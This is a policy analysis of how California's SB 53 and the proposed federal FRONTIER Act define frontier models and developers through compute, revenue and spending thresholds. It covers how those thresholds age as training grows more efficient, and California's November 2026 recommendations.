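California passed SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after the veto of SB 1047. According to the California Department of Technology, the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later training, as in New York's amended RAISE Act. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

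SB 53 gives no agency the power to change these definitions. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments replaced that power with a yearly report to the legislature.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend whether to update three definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones.

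These instructions refer to distance from the frontier and company size, but not to a fixed level of capability. Suppose the largest training runs used about 10^27 operations in late 2026, and the department wanted a threshold a tenth the size of the largest runs. The present threshold of 10^26 would be right, and at the growth rates used above, the department would recommend 10^27 about two years later. Over the same two years, a threshold that held capability constant would fall to 1.1 × 10^25, so by late 2028 the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 90.

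The department could still interpret "frontier" in terms of capability and recommend a lower threshold, since McCandlish disclosed that some Claude models had advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

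Among other factors, the department must weigh whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Thresholds based on computing operations or revenue would do better on all three than a capability test or a loss threshold. The department must also align with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

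The process is slow compared with the technology. The department reviewed only public input that arrived before 1 June 2026, and both McCandlish's disclosure and OpenAI's record of pretraining loss came later. After the report, the legislature has to pass a bill, and California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

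On that timetable, a threshold recommended in January 2027 would apply from January 2028, and the following year's revision would replace it in January 2029. If the department chose a number that was right on the day of its report and methods improved 3-fold a year, capability at the threshold would be three times too high when the number took effect and nine times too high when it was replaced. The department could avoid most of this error by choosing a number for the middle of 2028. That number would be about a fifth of the one that seemed right when the report was written, and capability at the threshold would stay within a factor of 1.7 of the target throughout 2028.

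### A federal line that officials could only raise

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, uses the same definition of a frontier model as SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could by regulation "increase" the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but the text contains no power to lower them. At least once every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

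The criteria are poorly suited to this power. The under secretary would have to set each threshold to cover the models and developers whose activities presented catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs, and inflation. Like the EU's AI Act, the bill groups cheaper hardware, which can be a reason to raise a FLOP line, with better algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower it. An under secretary who concluded that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous could only leave the line at 10^26.

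The bill would therefore let officials raise the threshold to offset the falling cost of reaching it and its growing distance from the frontier, but this would not stop models at the threshold from becoming more capable. If officials raised it just enough to keep the cost of reaching it constant, the capability of those models would grow as fast as under a fixed dollar threshold, which is faster than under a fixed FLOP threshold.

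The case for the restriction is that many companies fear an agency will keep extending its reach, and a power that can only narrow the law removes that fear. Arnold and Bernardo would address the same fear with a purpose clause, which leaves room for corrections in either direction. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would have to pass another law each time the threshold needed lowering.

The states could not easily fill the gap. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the bill would bar them from imposing new obligations on AI developers for independent auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. California's yearly review would then matter much less, since the state could hardly use a lower threshold to impose new duties of this kind.

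LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The thresholds and the one-way rule described here come from the July version and may still change.

### Why dollars came back as revenue and spending

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's test of training cost, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee initially proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, in addition to the FLOP threshold, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A September 2025 committee analysis shows that the figure had since risen to $500 million, one of several changes that addressed opponents' objections.

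Revenue is easier to establish than the cost of a training run, because companies already keep accounts of their sales. Measuring it doesn't require choosing between spot and contract prices for an H100 or deciding whether failed runs count. But revenue can be a poor guide to how much AI a company develops. Under SB 53, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no customers would not be a large developer, while a small laboratory owned by a large retailer would be, once it had trained a frontier model.

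An earlier federal draft also used $500 million in annual revenue, as ArcaMax reported. The July version of the FRONTIER Act replaced this with tests of revenue and spending on AI over 36 months, counting affiliates. A developer has to pass every test in its row:

| Category | Training run | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in the previous year | No test |
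| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |

Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents and publish reports on new frontier models. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Very large ones would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety practices continuously.

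The spending test covers money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. Failed experiments count, a question SB 1047 left open. But the company would have to separate development costs from the cost of running finished models for customers, and the same chips often do both. The test also counts what the company actually paid. Google, which gets its own chips at close to production cost, would reach $1 billion later than a rival that bought the same computing from Nvidia, although at Google's size this makes no difference.

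A spending test can cover a company sooner than a revenue test, because most of the spending comes before a model's release and the revenue comes after. Under SB 53, which uses revenue, a young company could train and sell a dangerous model before being counted as large. The FRONTIER Act would check spending totals on the first day of every month, and a company would have at least 90 days from first qualifying to publish its framework.

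SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add a company-level test to a FLOP threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for making the company-level test the main one. They suggest that a law could apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing, exceeds a certain amount. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their risky products change so quickly.

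Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved on earlier models largely through reinforcement learning and more computing time on each answer. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's FLOP line. A test based on the company would have covered both models.

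Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to become harder to define. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model with fewer than 10^26 operations. A law could cover the second model because of its origins, but then someone would have to decide how much of the discovery was the first model's work rather than the researchers'. A law that covers the developer instead mostly avoids this question.

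As of April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds. They accepted that extra thinking time improves a model's answers, but pointed out that when two models have the same thinking time, the one trained with more compute tends to do better. This is true on average, but it is less useful to a regulator in 2026, when efficient developers can match others with a small fraction of the compute.

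### Do company-level tests go out of date?

A company's total spending doesn't shrink when one training run gets cheaper, because the company would probably spend the savings on more experiments or a bigger model. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on AI every three years and trains a model with 10^26 operations. The run costs $155 million at the late-2026 price used above and $63 million three years later. SB 1047's dollar threshold would cover the first run and exempt the second. The FRONTIER Act would treat the developer as large both times because its total spending hadn't fallen, provided it had enough revenue and its run exceeded 10^26 operations.

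Capability below the line still grows, however. If a company spends a total of E dollars and puts a share f of it into one final training run, then:

capability just under a spending line = f × E × p × a

This grows by p × a each year, as it does at an ordinary dollar line, but the starting point depends on f. A company just below $1 billion that put a tenth of its money into one final run could spend about $100 million on it, which is SB 1047's old figure. At $155 million for 10^26 operations, that buys 6.5 × 10^25 operations, too few to reach the FLOP line. If the company put half its money into the run, it could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations and still have only the lowest tier's duties.

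A small, efficient company escapes company-level tests altogether. Magic's larger run cost about $4 million, and a company would need about 250 runs of that size to spend $1 billion. Both SB 53 and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would miss such a developer because it is small by any financial measure. Company-level tests track known large developers well but are weak at catching unexpected advances by others.

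Thresholds based on company spending do protect small developers for longer. A company that spends less than $333 million a year never reaches $1 billion in 36 months. The three-year window also gives growing companies some extra time. A start-up that raises its spending 2.4-fold every year reaches the threshold only when its latest year's spending is about $630 million.

These thresholds still go out of date relative to the frontier, though, as any fixed sum does. If total AI spending grows as fast as the lower estimate for frontier training runs, 2.4-fold a year, a company at the $1 billion line would pass $10 billion about 32 months later. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would then include companies that are in the middle tier today, if their revenue had also grown enough. The power to raise thresholds suits this problem, since a regulator that wants to keep a tier for the largest spenders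 will only need to move its threshold up.

The FLOP line in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act continues to go out of date despite the company-level tests, because a company's revenue or spending matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Even then, the safety framework that the FRONTIER Act requires only has to cover the company's frontier models. The Claude models that McCandlish described would fall outside it, even though Anthropic makes them. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed SB 53.

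Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this by regulating the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets and guards against sabotage by insiders. A falling FLOP requirement would then no longer matter for companies that are already covered. A legislature could also set a low FLOP line for everyone else and require only a short report from anyone who crosses it, so that the government would at least learn of an unexpectedly capable model from a small company.

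### California's November 2026 recommendations

California has begun to reconsider SB 53 before the Department of Technology's first report is due. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on independent verification, emergency shutdown and incident reporting, and his office announced the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes state-set baseline standards for all AI developers and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

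A standard that really applied to every developer would have no threshold to go out of date. But it would not exempt small developers, so the burden it imposed would depend entirely on how demanding the baseline was. The announcement refers to independent oversight for "powerful AI models", which suggests that the legislature would still need some way to decide which models those are. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists which companies to cover among the first decisions California has to make.

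The announcement ties the recommendations to dozens of recent AI security incidents. McCandlish blamed the 10^26 FLOP threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He may be right, but he was defending Anthropic's proposal for a lower threshold, and his statement doesn't show that the threshold was the only obstacle to regulating the incident.

A reporting law may not cover an incident because the model is too small or because the law doesn't list that type of event. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a developer to report losing control of a model only if the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Lowering the threshold would bring in smaller models without changing the list of events. California's recommendations include wider incident reporting, which could add more types of events, but smaller models would remain exempt unless the legislature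 also changed the definition of a frontier model.

Any change will be up to the next governor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027. He has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's advice on the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds is due the same month, so legislators could consider the law's scope and its new duties together.
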